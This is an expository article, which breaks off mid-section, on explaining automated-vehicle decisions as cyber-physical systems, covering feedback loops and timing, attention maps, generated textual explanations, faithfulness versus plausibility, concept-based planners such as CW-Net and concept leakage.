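# Explaining the Decisions of Automated Vehicles as Cyber-Physical Systems

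## How a cyber-physical system differs from ordinary software, and what explaining one means

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. Cameras, radar and other sensors measure the surroundings, a computer works out where the vehicle should go next, and actuators turn the wheels and apply the brakes. Some of these vehicles need a person ready to take over, while others carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

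Engineers used to write most of the driving rules by hand, but neural networks now make a growing share of the decisions. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are learned from examples, often millions of them. Nobody can find the reason for a particular swerve by reading the weights. When a vehicle that relies on neural networks brakes for no visible cause or fails to brake for an obvious hazard, passengers, engineers and courts all have good reason to ask why.

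Researchers disagree about how to explain an automated vehicle's decisions. Some want to build the neural network so that each decision has to pass through quantities people can read. Others keep the network's design and study it after training, or train it to write out its reasons before it acts. Another group thinks an explanation has to cover the whole vehicle and the road it drives on, not only the network. Some engineers doubt that explanations improve safety much and would rather work on testing and hard limits. Engineers call this kind of machine a cyber-physical system, and part of the disagreement is about properties that ordinary software lacks.

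### Computation tied to a physical process

Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, defines a cyber-physical system in *Cyber Physical Systems* (2008) as computation joined to physical processes, usually in a feedback loop, so that each affects the other. Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined the term around 2006, according to Lee's later review, *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, which traces "cyber" to Norbert Wiener's cybernetics and from there to the Greek word for helmsman. Feedback control is older than software. During the Second World War, Wiener worked on guns that aimed themselves at aircraft without using a digital computer.

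A payroll program reads the hours worked, computes the wages and stops, and its output does not change the hours it read. An automated car's steering, however, changes the next camera image, so any steering error affects the next input. Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, point out that this breaks a standard assumption of machine learning, that a model's outputs do not affect the test examples it receives. A model can therefore score well on recorded images and still drive badly.

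Lee returns to time more often than to any other property. In *Computing Needs Time*, a 2009 article, Lee notes that time passes whether or not a program uses it and that, unlike memory or (up to a point) battery charge, it cannot be saved for later. A payroll run that stalls for half a second still produces the same result, slightly late, but a moving car keeps going while its computer stalls. Faster is not always better either, because an engine controller that fires the spark plugs early is as wrong as one that fires them late.

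A cyber-physical system must also handle concurrency, meaning that many things happen at once. A pedestrian may step off the kerb while the van ahead brakes and the light changes. The software has to read several sensor streams and drive several actuators in parallel, usually by means of threads, which are sequences of instructions that run alongside one another and often share memory. Lee (2006), in *Cyber-Physical Systems*, a position paper for a workshop, calls threads a poor match for the concurrency of the physical world because they can interleave in so many orders that programmers miss some. Lee's review gives the example of one task that turns a motor on and another that then turns it off. If the two run in the reverse order, the motor is left running. The same review mentions Toyota, whose engine software let concurrent threads share unguarded variables. Investigators of reported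 unintended acceleration severely criticised that design, though no conclusive evidence tied it to any such event.

Because a car has mass, software cannot change its speed from 50 to 0 in one instruction, as it can with a variable. Commands act through tyres, brake pads and a road surface, each with limits that the software did not set. Designers also cannot list everything that might appear on a street, as they can list the inputs that a payroll program accepts. In a 2008 paper, Lee warns of brittle designs, in which a small departure from the expected conditions causes a catastrophic failure. A driving error can also do permanent harm, such as killing a pedestrian, whereas an operator can restore a corrupted database from a backup.

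None of this was entirely new in 2006, since cars, aircraft and washing machines already contained computers, known as embedded systems. Lee describes most of these as closed boxes: small programs inside a product, with no outside connection that could alter their behaviour. Engineers could test the box on a bench and trust the results, and they saw the main difficulty as fitting the program into a small memory and a slow chip. Bench testing is not enough for networked systems with many functions, because nobody can try the software under every condition it might meet. An automated vehicle is further still from a closed box, because even without a network connection, it receives inputs from the street that no bench test includes.

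### A correct program and a failed system

Lee's central argument is about what it means for a program to be correct. The definition of C, which Lee calls the most widely used language for cyber-physical systems in a review, specifies what each instruction does to the data. If a program is simple and has no threads, a programmer can count on the computer to follow that definition exactly, with almost perfect reliability, billions of times over.

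The definition doesn't specify how long any of it takes. A program can therefore compute every value correctly and still send the brake command too late to help. By the standards of the language, the program ran correctly, even though the car didn't do what it should. Lee calls this a failure of abstraction, because the description programmers work with leaves out something the machine's behaviour depends on. In the words of *Computing Needs Time*, "Timeliness is a semantic property, not a quality factor."

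Evidence about how a cyber-physical system behaves therefore depends on the hardware as well as the code. Two processors can both run the same C code correctly but with different timing, and the physical system attached to them will behave differently. Lee's example is the fly-by-wire aircraft, whose controls run through software. Manufacturers stockpile enough microprocessors for perhaps fifty years of production, because the authorities certified the program on that particular chip and switching to a newer one would mean repeating the certification. Even a bug fix is risky, because it may change the timing of something else.

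Lee grants that engineers do meet deadlines in practice. They buy faster processors than they need, switch off features that make timing erratic, and leave wide margins. Lee's complaint is that they must then rely on expensive tests of the finished machine for assurance, because no analysis of the program could provide it. The argument shows that someone who understands every line of the program may still be unable to say why the car stopped late, though it does not show that software-driven brakes must fail.

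Neural networks also widen that gap. The code of a trained network mostly specifies how to multiply and add, while its response to a picture of a cyclist depends on the learned weights. Zablocki and colleagues observe that an expert may broadly understand the structure of such a model while the values of those weights remain unexplained. Reading the code of a neural driving system therefore isn't enough to determine when it will act or why.

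### The loop in three equations

Researchers who try to prove such systems safe write the feedback loop down compactly. The version in Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, divides time into steps, numbered t, and comes to three equations:

State change: s(t+1) = f( s(t), u(t) )

Controller: u(t) = π( o(t) )

Sensor: o(t) = h( s(t), ω )

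The state s holds the relevant physical facts, such as the car's position and steering angle. The action u is the command sent to the actuators. The function f represents the physics. It takes the current state and command and returns the state one step later. The observation o is the sensor's output, here a camera image, and the controller π turns that image into a command. The function h represents the whole process that produces the image from the world. It depends on the state and on ω, which covers conditions such as lighting that change the image without changing where anything is.

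Substituting the sensor and controller equations into the state equation gives s(t+1) = f( s(t), π( h( s(t), ω ) ) ), a loop in which the state at each step is used to produce the next. The controller receives pixels rather than s itself, so it can respond to a pedestrian only through the pedestrian's image.

Ma and colleagues assume that f is known and that h, which is harder to model, is not. Mechanics has good models of how a car moves, but nobody has a formula for how a wet street at dusk turns into pixels. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, write the same loop as one equation and add a disturbance term to the physics for the pushes and slips that the model of motion leaves out. They require the system to be safe under every disturbance and every lighting or weather condition in a stated range. To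 prove this, they have to replace the real camera with a learned image generator, so the proof applies to the real vehicle only as far as the generator is accurate.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the state needs only two numbers, the gap d in metres and the speed v in metres per second. The command u is the rate of braking. Over a step of δ seconds, the speed falls by uδ and the gap shrinks by vδ − ½uδ², as long as the car is moving. These two rules fully define f, whereas the functions h and π for the same scene may take millions of weights to write down or approximate.

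### The same command, half a second late

Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h, which is 13.89 m/s, and can brake at 8 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road. From the moment the brakes bite, it needs v²/(2u) = 13.89²/16 = 12.06 metres to stop. If the command comes late, the car first covers v times the delay at full speed. Put an obstacle 13 metres ahead at the moment when the command ought to come, and the results are these:

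| Delay of the command | Travelled before braking | Travelled while braking | Stopping distance | At the obstacle, 13 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 12.06 m | 12.06 m | stops 0.94 m short |
| 0.1 s | 1.39 m | 12.06 m | 13.45 m | hits it at about 10 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 6.94 m | 12.06 m | 19.00 m | hits it at about 35 km/h |

At 35 km/h the car still has half of its initial kinetic energy. The braking command was correct and identical in every row. The explanation "The car braked because there was an obstacle" is also true in every row, including the one with the serious crash.

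Delays of this size can occur without any unusual fault. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) models the physical side as continuous and the controller as running once per period, and it allows for the time each run takes. If a hazard appears just after one reading, the controller cannot respond until the next reading has been taken and the network has finished computing. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, sampled their data ten times a second, so the wait for the next reading could alone take up nearly all of the 0.1 seconds. Longer delays have other causes. Lee's slides, *Time for High Confidence Software Systems*, list several, including sensors locked out for an indeterminate time, messages that interleave unpredictably, and a remote fault that goes undetected for a long while.

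The loop can also fail for reasons other than timing. Low sun may wash the obstacle out of the image, which is a failure in h. The network may respond wrongly to a good image, which is a failure of π. Or the road may be slick, so that the tyres can manage only 4 m/s². The car then needs 24.1 metres to brake to a stop even with a prompt command, and the explanation lies in f, together with an approach speed that was too high for the surface. All three failures look like the same collision from outside, but an account of the network's reasoning properly explains only the second. Jha (2021) makes a similar criticism of the whole field in *An Overview on the Explainability of Cyber-Physical Systems*, arguing that the popular explanation methods concentrate on the decision software and usually overlook the physical context in which it runs.

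Because of the loop, an explanation also has to cover a sequence of decisions. A collision at step 40 may result from a slight drift at step 10 that no single later decision could undo. One established kind of formal explanation is a set of input features whose values guarantee the network's output, whatever values the other features take. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) extends this definition from a single output to a sequence of decisions and demonstrates it on a navigation task on a grid and on a robot navigation system, both much simpler than driving on a street.

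An automated vehicle's actions change what it senses next, so it matters whether a test includes this feedback. An open-loop test runs the software on recorded data and compares its outputs with what a human driver did, but those outputs don't affect the recording. In a closed-loop test, on a track or in a simulator, they do affect what the vehicle senses next. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) argues that finding a vision module's faults in isolation doesn't show whether the closed-loop system is safe. A misjudged lane marking may be harmless if the next image corrects it, while a tiny bias may be dangerous if it acts in the same direction at every step.

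### From sensors to motion

In a real vehicle, the controller π is a large body of software, traditionally divided into stages. Perception turns raw sensor data into a description of the scene, such as a cyclist eight metres ahead and slightly to the right, with a parked van beyond. Prediction estimates where moving things will go, for instance that the cyclist will swing out to pass the van. Planning then chooses a trajectory, the sequence of future positions for the vehicle to follow, which might involve slowing down and staying behind the cyclist. Control converts the trajectory into steering angles, throttle and brake pressure, and corrects small deviations as they arise.

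The decision model chooses what the vehicle does next. Where the stages are separate, it is the planner, which takes a description of the scene and outputs a trajectory. Stanley, which won a desert race held by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005, and Boss, which won the agency's urban contest in 2007, both had this kind of layout.

Separate modules let an investigator check each stage of a decision. If the perception log contains no cyclist, the planner is very unlikely to have yielded to one. Zablocki and colleagues therefore call these pipelines somewhat interpretable, but they note two drawbacks. The hand-chosen intermediate descriptions are not proven to be the best ones for driving, and errors in an early stage propagate to later ones. A perception module may also be a neural network itself, in which case an investigator can see that it reported a distance of eight metres but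 not why. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) divides such a system into sensor, perception network, control and vehicle dynamics, and identifies the perception network as the part that is hard to specify formally.

Other developers train a single network that takes camera images, and perhaps the current speed, and outputs a trajectory or direct commands for steering and acceleration. It commonly learns by imitating recordings of human drivers. The idea goes back to Dean Pomerleau's neural driving model of 1988 and became popular with deep learning. This design avoids hand-made interfaces, but it also removes the natural places to inspect the system. Engineers can add an output that lists the detected objects, but unless the network computes the trajectory from that list, the list can be right while the driving depends on something else.

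A vision-language-action model is a more recent variant that takes in images and text and produces both text and driving actions. Before it outputs a trajectory, it may write a reasoning trace describing the scene and the choice it is about to make. A trace might read, "There is a cyclist beside a parked van. The cyclist may move left, so slow down and keep behind." Of the three designs, this one's output is the easiest to read, because a module's log needs an engineer to interpret it and a bare network outputs only numbers. But the fluency of the trace is not evidence of whether the trajectory depends on it.

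### What an explanation draws on, and where it sits

Researchers use some of the same terms for explanations in different ways. Kim and colleagues contrast introspective explanations, which rest on the system's internal state, with rationalizations, which justify its behaviour "in a post-hoc manner". Zablocki and colleagues contrast post-hoc explanations with systems that are transparent by design, so an explanation taken from deep inside a trained network still counts as post-hoc. Jha defines intrinsic explanations as those produced from a system's inner states and algorithms, but includes LIME among them. LIME varies a model's input, observes the output and fits a simpler model to the pattern, without examining the original model's internals.

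Asking two questions separately clears up much of the confusion. The first is whether the explanation draws on the internal state of the model that made the decision or only on what is visible from outside. The second is whether the command depends on the explanation or someone added the explanation afterwards.

An introspective explanation draws on the internal state, wherever the explanation is produced. A post-hoc explanation is made for an already trained model without changing how that model decides. An explanation can be both, such as a heat map computed from the inner activations of a trained network. A rationalization is a post-hoc explanation that justifies the behaviour without access to the internal state. A built-in explanation is an introspective explanation made of intermediate quantities that the model must use to reach its decision.

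Kim and colleagues' driving model supplies examples of most of the combinations. Its controller multiplies the features of each image region by an attention weight before it computes the command, so the map of those weights comes from inside the model and is also a step in the decision. The model also produces sentences. In one version, the sentence generator uses the controller's attention, so its sentences draw on the internal state, but they are added on because steering and acceleration do not depend on them. In another version, the generator receives the command it has to justify and forms a separate attention map, so its sentences are rationalizations that come from outside the controller and are added on.

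*Rationalization* (2017) introduced the idea for artificial agents. It describes a system that learns to produce the explanation a human would most likely give if they were in control. This explanation need not reflect how the agent actually chose. The hope was that people without a technical background would find these explanations easier to follow and would trust the agent more.

The remaining explanations come from outside the decision model but are still part of the decision. In a hypothetical example, a separate language model examines the camera image and writes "cyclist ahead, keep back", and the planner takes that sentence as one of its inputs. The language model has no access to the planner's internal state, but removing its sentence may change the trajectory.

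Reasoning traces are hard to classify as either built-in explanations or rationalizations. The same network writes the trace and then outputs the trajectory, which suggests a built-in explanation. But if the trajectory would have been the same whatever the trace contained, the trace is a rationalization, even though it was written first. Only an experiment can distinguish the two cases. A counterfactual test, for example, changes one thing, here the stated reason, and observes whether the decision changes with it.

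### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can also be judged by whether it is faithful and whether it is plausible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines these terms for language processing, but the definitions apply unchanged to driving. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. Neither property implies the other. For example, "I slowed for the cyclist" is very plausible when a cyclist is in view, but it is unfaithful if the network in fact responded to a van's brake lights.

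The pair regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. They also invent an example to show that a useful explanation need not be faithful. In it, an explanation system highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

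Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, a rule that applies to much of the research on driving explanations. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. People asked to rate explanations are rating plausibility instead. The human-written sentences used to train driving models to produce explanations have the same weakness. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are often rationalizations written by someone watching the video, not by the driver, and that nobody can obtain a true record of what the controller was "thinking".

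Researchers disagree about whether explanations built into a system are faithful. Zablocki and colleagues state that the explanations of transparent systems are faithful by design. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier argued against such claims, saying that a model should be called "inherently interpretable" only after someone has checked that it is. Their example is attention maps, which many researchers had accepted as inherently interpretable before checks cast doubt on them. The sceptical position seems safer for vehicles. If a decision must pass through a certain quantity, the design can guarantee that the quantity affects the decision, but not that it means what its label suggests.

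Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a critic can find an input on which it misleads. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that may vary between models, tasks and regions of the input, rather than requiring perfection. A method might, for example, be reliable on motorways and poor at unmarked junctions. Measuring the degree remains hard. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly and have to rely on stand-in tests, whose results can vary across tasks and models.

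### Who wants to know

How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on who is asking. A passenger who feels the car brake on an empty street mostly wants to know whether something is wrong. One short sentence is enough, though the passenger cannot check it. Kim and colleagues concede that rationalizations can help passengers accept the car's behaviour, but they are less useful to anyone who wants to understand what caused it. The harm from a plausible falsehood is also hardest to notice with passengers, since one who hears a good reason for every odd manoeuvre may go on trusting a car that deserves less trust.

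A safety driver sits in the vehicle to supervise it and takes over if it errs. Zablocki and colleagues sort the people who need explanations into three groups: users and citizens; designers and certifiers; and legal bodies, regulators and insurers. The safety driver fits none of these groups well. He or she needs to know about the next few seconds, such as whether the system has detected a cyclist and will slow down. At 50 km/h, the car travels almost 14 metres for every second the driver spends reading an explanation. A display of what the vehicle has detected and where it is about to go may help more than any explanation of why, provided that the display shows the data the planner is actually using.

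Engineers have more time and need more detail. They want to know which situations make the system fail, whether the fault lies in perception, planning or the training data, and whether a repair has removed the cause or only the symptom. An unfaithful explanation can lead them to the wrong repair. If the heat map highlights the cyclist when the network was responding to the van, they will collect more pictures of cyclists and the fault will remain.

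After harm has occurred, investigators and courts want to establish what happened and who is answerable. Zablocki and colleagues expect them to ask for exhaustive and precise accounts, which experts may study for a long time, possibly with access to the training data and source code. An investigator also has the widest question of the four. It covers why the network output a particular trajectory, the state of the road, the glare on the lens, the age of the image the network was using, and the time at which the brake command reached the brakes.

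## The case for building the explanation into the decision

An engineer who relies on an unfaithful explanation may repair the wrong fault. One way to prevent this is to stop producing the explanation separately. The designer splits the decision model in two, places a small set of readable quantities between the halves, such as how close the car is to a cyclist, and lets nothing else through. In the notation of the feedback loop, the controller becomes

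u = r( c( o ) )

Here c turns the camera image o into the readable quantities, and r turns those quantities into a command or a trajectory.

If two images produce the same readable quantities, the command must be the same however much the images differ, because r receives nothing else. Any feature of the street that affected the decision must therefore have changed at least one of these quantities, so a complete list of their values cannot omit a cause. A post-hoc explanation doesn't have this guarantee. Someone has to check it against the network for each new kind of scene, and even if it has correctly described what caused the network's decisions many times before, it may not do so for a crash.

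Such a design also lets an engineer run counterfactual tests by overwriting the cyclist value, leaving the others unchanged and running r again. Each test takes a fraction of a second and needs no real cyclist.

All of this holds for the quantities as numbers, but people read them as words, and most of the objections concern the translation from numbers into words.

### Attention as the readable layer

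Attention was an early candidate for the layer between the halves. A convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, describes each region i of the picture by a list of numbers x_i. A smaller network gives each region a score e_i, and two formulas turn the scores into a single summary y:

α_i = exp(e_i) / Σ_j exp(e_j)

y = Σ_i α_i x_i

The first formula makes the attention weights α positive and scales them to add up to 1. If the region with the cyclist scores 2 and two other regions score 0, the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The second formula pools the regions in those proportions, and the rest of the network receives only the pooled result. A region with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing, so a heat map of the weights narrows down which regions could have caused the decision.

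Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network of this sort to predict steering, using about 16 hours of recorded human driving. They kept the weighted regions side by side instead of adding them up, because that predicted the steering better. Attention reduced accuracy little, if at all. On one set of test recordings, the average steering error was 2.44 to 2.56 degrees with attention, depending on a setting, and 2.54 degrees without it. An older design based its decisions only on hand-picked measurements, such as lane curvature and the distance to the cars ahead, which Kim and Canny say reduced control accuracy by 40% or more.

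But a region can have a high attention weight without influencing the steering prediction. A network has to put some weight on a place to establish that nothing is there, and this one put weight on trees and bushes in spots where road signs often stand. Kim and Canny added a step called causal filtering to remove such regions. Their program scatters 500 points over the image, more densely where attention is high, and groups neighbouring points into blobs. It then blanks out the pixels of one blob at a time, runs the network again and measures how much worse the steering prediction gets. A blob stays on the map only if removing it makes a difference. On two of the datasets, the program deleted 62% and 58% of the blobs.

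So most of the patches on an unfiltered map had no real effect on the steering, although all of them fed into the decision. The filter can also be wrong, since a blacked-out patch resembles nothing in the training recordings and may change the output for that reason alone. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) added plain attention to ChauffeurNet, another driving network, and found the maps too "vague and verbose" to make the model any easier to interpret.

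### Sentences tied to the controller's attention

Even a clean attention map doesn't show how a highlighted object affected the vehicle's decision. A bright patch over a cyclist is equally consistent with braking, swerving, and continuing while leaving the cyclist plenty of room. A year after the causal-filtering work, Kim and colleagues added written explanations.

Their controller takes the four latest video frames and measurements of the car's motion. It divides the view into 240 regions, pools them using the formula above and passes the result to a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next. The controller outputs an acceleration and a change of course. Training penalises differences between these outputs and the human driver's actions. It also penalises the entropy of the attention weights, which measures how widely they are spread. Raising the entropy penalty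 concentrates the weights on fewer regions.

The researchers then froze the controller and trained a second recurrent network to write text. This generator takes pooled features from a series of frames and the controller's two commands, and produces a description and a reason, such as "The car stops because the light is red". The version that shares the controller's attention has what they call strong alignment, while the version with a separate attention map produces rationalizations. Weak alignment is an intermediate version in which the generator computes its own attention weights, but training penalises any divergence from the controller's.

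The penalty for weak alignment is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions departs from another. With α^c for the controller's weights and α^j for the generator's, it is

D = Σ_i α^c_i ( log α^c_i − log α^j_i )

and it equals zero when the two maps agree. If the controller puts 0.8 of its weight on the cyclist and 0.2 on a van, and the generator does the reverse, D is 0.83. Training multiplies this by a constant and adds it to the other errors, which pushes the generator's map towards the controller's.

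No dataset of driving explanations existed to train on, so the group built one, the Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation dataset (BDD-X). It contains 6,984 dashcam videos of about 40 seconds each, more than 77 hours in all. Paid annotators who knew US traffic rules watched the videos as if they were driving instructors and wrote down what the driver did and why, covering about 26,000 actions.

The researchers scored the generated reasons with CIDEr-D, which counts the word sequences that a sentence shares with the annotators' sentences and gives rare sequences more weight. They also asked three people to rate each reason for 250 randomly chosen clips, and counted a reason as correct if at least two of them judged it correct.

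| Version | CIDEr-D score of the reasons | Reasons rated correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | 61.99 | 64.0% |
| Strong alignment | 66.09 | 62.4% |
| Weak alignment | 69.52 | 66.0% |

In the last column, weak alignment and rationalization differ by five clips out of 250. The choice of clips adds chance variation of around three percentage points to each figure, so the ratings do not establish any order among the three.

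A larger gap would not have shown much either, because annotators and raters were both onlookers and the two measures score plausibility. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong alignment may have performed poorly because the controller puts weight on places where a stop sign could be, which may confuse a generator restricted to the same evidence. The higher CIDEr-D scores do show that the controller's attention contains information that helps in writing reasons people recognise, but this is evidence about plausibility.

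The experiment also put a price on readability. These are the controller's average errors as the researchers raised the penalty that makes attention sparser:

| Strength of the sparsity penalty | Error in acceleration (m/s²) | Error in course (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.29 | 6.06 |
| 10 | 2.33 | 6.10 |
| 100 | 2.68 | 6.17 |
| 1,000 | 5.02 | 6.94 |

A penalty strength of 100 produced the best text scores, but the error in acceleration was 17% higher than with no penalty. At a strength of 1,000, the error more than doubled.

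### A planner wrapped in concepts

The Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, uses named concepts instead of the image regions used by the earlier models. Eoin Kenny, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and colleagues there and at the robotaxi company Motional published it in *Nature* in September 2026. They started with a planner that Motional had already trained. The planner encodes the scene as a long list of numbers, gives each candidate trajectory a score called a reward, and follows the trajectory with the highest reward.

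The wrapper keeps the encoder but freezes its weights. A new concept classifier reads the encoder's output and estimates how far each concept applies, for instance "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". These estimates form a concept layer. A new reward layer replaces the old one and computes the rewards from the concepts. It is trained to reproduce the original planner's behaviour, so that the wrapped vehicle drives as before. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the classifier was trained on 130 million driving scenes, each with several concept labels.

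A simplified example with invented numbers shows the benefit of this. A car is coming up behind a cyclist who is about to pass a parked van, and it can take one of two trajectories. The classifier rates each trajectory from 0 to 1 on three concepts, and the reward is a weighted sum of these ratings.

| Concept | Weight | Pass the cyclist | Stay behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to cyclist | −4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
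| Approaching stopped vehicle | −2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Keeping up speed | +3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Reward | | −2.1 | −0.5 |

The car stays behind because that trajectory's reward is higher by 1.6. The cyclist concept contributes 2.8 to that margin and the stopped vehicle 0.6, while speed subtracts 1.8. If an engineer lowers "close to cyclist" to 0.2 for the passing trajectory, its reward rises to 0.7 and the car passes. Lowering "approaching stopped vehicle" to 0.3 instead raises the reward only to −1.5, and the car still stays behind. Anyone can therefore check the explanation "It stayed back because of the cyclist" against the arithmetic, but heat maps and generated sentences don't come with such a check.

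Wrapping the planner reduced driving quality only slightly. Momchil Tomov, who works at Motional and is one of the paper's two senior authors, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) a difference of less than 1% when the team benchmarked CW-Net against leading driving algorithms. Hand-picked measurements had once caused a 40% loss, so this result removes the most practical objection to built-in explanations. An average score is a weaker measure of performance in rare scenes, which contribute little to it and are where people most want an explanation.

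What the concepts explain also depends on which planner drives the car. The reward layer learned to copy the original planner's choices, but two models can make the same choice for different reasons. The concepts are part of the decision if the wrapped planner drives, but if the original planner drives and the wrapper only runs alongside it to fill a display, they are a post-hoc explanation of the original planner's decisions.

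### What the word on the display refers to

Kenny calls CW-Net "causally faithful", and Tomov writes that the final decision-making stage acts only on the concepts. MIT News makes the slightly weaker claim that the method forces that stage to use them. A stage that has to use the concepts might also use other information, and the guarantee depends on it not doing so.

Only testing can show what the unit labelled "close to cyclist" responds to. In the paper's preprint, the classifier had a recall of 77% and a precision of 23%, meaning that it found 77% of the cases in which a concept applied, but only 23% of the concepts it reported matched the label.

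Low precision is common for rare events. Suppose a cyclist is close in 100 scenes out of 10,000. At those rates, the classifier finds 77 of them and raises about 258 false alarms, which is under 3% of the scenes without a close cyclist. This is far better than guessing, but when a passenger reads "close to cyclist" on a display, no cyclist will be close about three times in four.

A false alarm can mean two different things. The planner may be treating the scene as if it contained a cyclist, so the display correctly reports the planner's state even though no cyclist is there. Such a report is useful to engineers, and in one of the road tests it led the team to a stopped vehicle that existed only in the planner's estimate. Alternatively, the unit labelled "cyclist" may respond to something broader, perhaps any narrow upright object near the kerb. The arithmetic in the toy case would be the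 same, but the explanation "because of the cyclist" would be false. Precision and recall can't distinguish the two cases, since both produce the same mismatch with the label. To tell them apart, someone would have to show the planner signposts, pushchairs and cyclists in otherwise identical scenes and see which ones activate the unit.

### Information hidden in the decimals

A correctly named unit can still carry information that its name doesn't describe. The toy reward layer receives a number such as 0.9 rather than a yes or no. If the classifier tends to output 0.90 for a close cyclist on a wet road and 0.85 on a dry one, the reward layer can respond to the wetness. With a weight of −4, the difference changes the reward by 0.2, which is enough to decide between two nearly tied trajectories, even though the display shows "close to cyclist" in both cases.

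Researchers call this concept leakage and have studied it mostly in concept bottleneck models, which are image classifiers with the same two-part design. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* with a model that had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were always false and contained no information about the task. The model should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

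They had even trained the concept classifier first, without reference to the task, so nothing in its training rewarded encoding extra information. Its probabilities still carried that information because they reflected how far an image lay from the boundary between four and not-four. A nine may look more like a four than a zero does, and the second network learned to use the resulting small differences in probability.

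*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) turns the idea into a quantity:

leakage = H( y | c ) − H( y | ĉ, c )

H stands for uncertainty in bits, y for the answer, c for the concepts as yes-or-no values, and ĉ for the classifier's graded values. The formula measures how much the graded values reduce uncertainty about the answer once the yes-or-no values are known. In the digit example, the first term is one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and an accuracy of 69% implies that at least about 0.11 bits leaked.

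Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task whose answer depended on three independent facts and gave the model units for two of them. A network given the true values of those two facts scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model with two graded units scored 0.999, so it had encoded the missing fact in units named after the other two. Rounding the values to yes or no may not fully prevent leakage, because they also found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the images than one would expect.

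*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the training objective, which requires each unit to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other information. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective. This also undermines the easy counterfactual test, because overwriting the cyclist value overwrites whatever else the unit contained, and the change in the trajectory may come from that. The paper proposes an added penalty on any part of a unit's value that the concept label alone does not predict. At its limit, this penalty would give "close to cyclist" the same value for every close cyclist, whether a wobbling child or a steady commuter, although the difference could matter a great deal for planning.

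### The defence of leakage

The most direct reply to this work is that leakage may be worth having. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) starts from the observation that concept lists are nearly always incomplete. When a list is incomplete, a model without leakage discards information the task needs.

In one experiment, two models had to identify bird species from 22 named concepts. The first model, built to avoid leakage, was right 47.6% of the time. The second had 500 extra unlabelled units and was right 73.3% of the time, while predicting the named concepts almost equally well. Its training penalized errors made when the correct concept values were filled in by hand, which pushes the model to keep relying on the named units. The penalty seems to have worked, since for an average species, 4.3 of the second model's five most important units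 were also among the first model's top five. Two separately trained copies of the first model shared 4.5. When the second model was trained without the penalty, its overlap with the first fell to 2.0.

Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that such leakage is benign and that a partial explanation is still useful. This is persuasive for bird identification, but it gives up this section's strong opening claim, because a reader can no longer reconstruct the decision from the 22 values. Espinosa Zarlenga also does not try to rebut the worry that leakage helps models learn accidental correlations, and accepts that it may seriously harm interventions when conditions differ from the training data. That is a concern for vehicles on public roads, which meet new conditions all the time.

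The bird results also affect how to interpret CW-Net's small loss of performance. If a short list of concepts usually reduces accuracy, a planner that loses less than 1% either has an unusually complete list or gets some of its information through the decimals of its concept values. The benchmark doesn't show which. A leakage test could, and several now exist. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, checked one mainly on synthetic data, where they could control how much leaked. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a simpler test that shuffles the concepts, which should reduce a model that relies on their meaning to chance performance. One image classifier passed that paper's tests, while another leaked strongly through its graded values. Leakage therefore depends on the design, and engineers could measure it in a planner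 before they vouch for its explanations.

### Newer planners and looser claims

Julie Shah of MIT, the other senior author of the CW-Net paper, also co-wrote a successor, *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026). It argues that the link between concepts and outputs is typically only a correlation. A driving model may activate "passenger pickup" even when that concept has no effect on the manoeuvre. In the paper's network, CCW-Net, the input can affect the output only through the concepts, and training adds three main penalties. The first applies when concepts absent from a scene affect the output. The second applies when the separate contributions of the concepts present do not add up to the expert's action. The third applies when the contributions are not additive, a property that the toy case has by construction.

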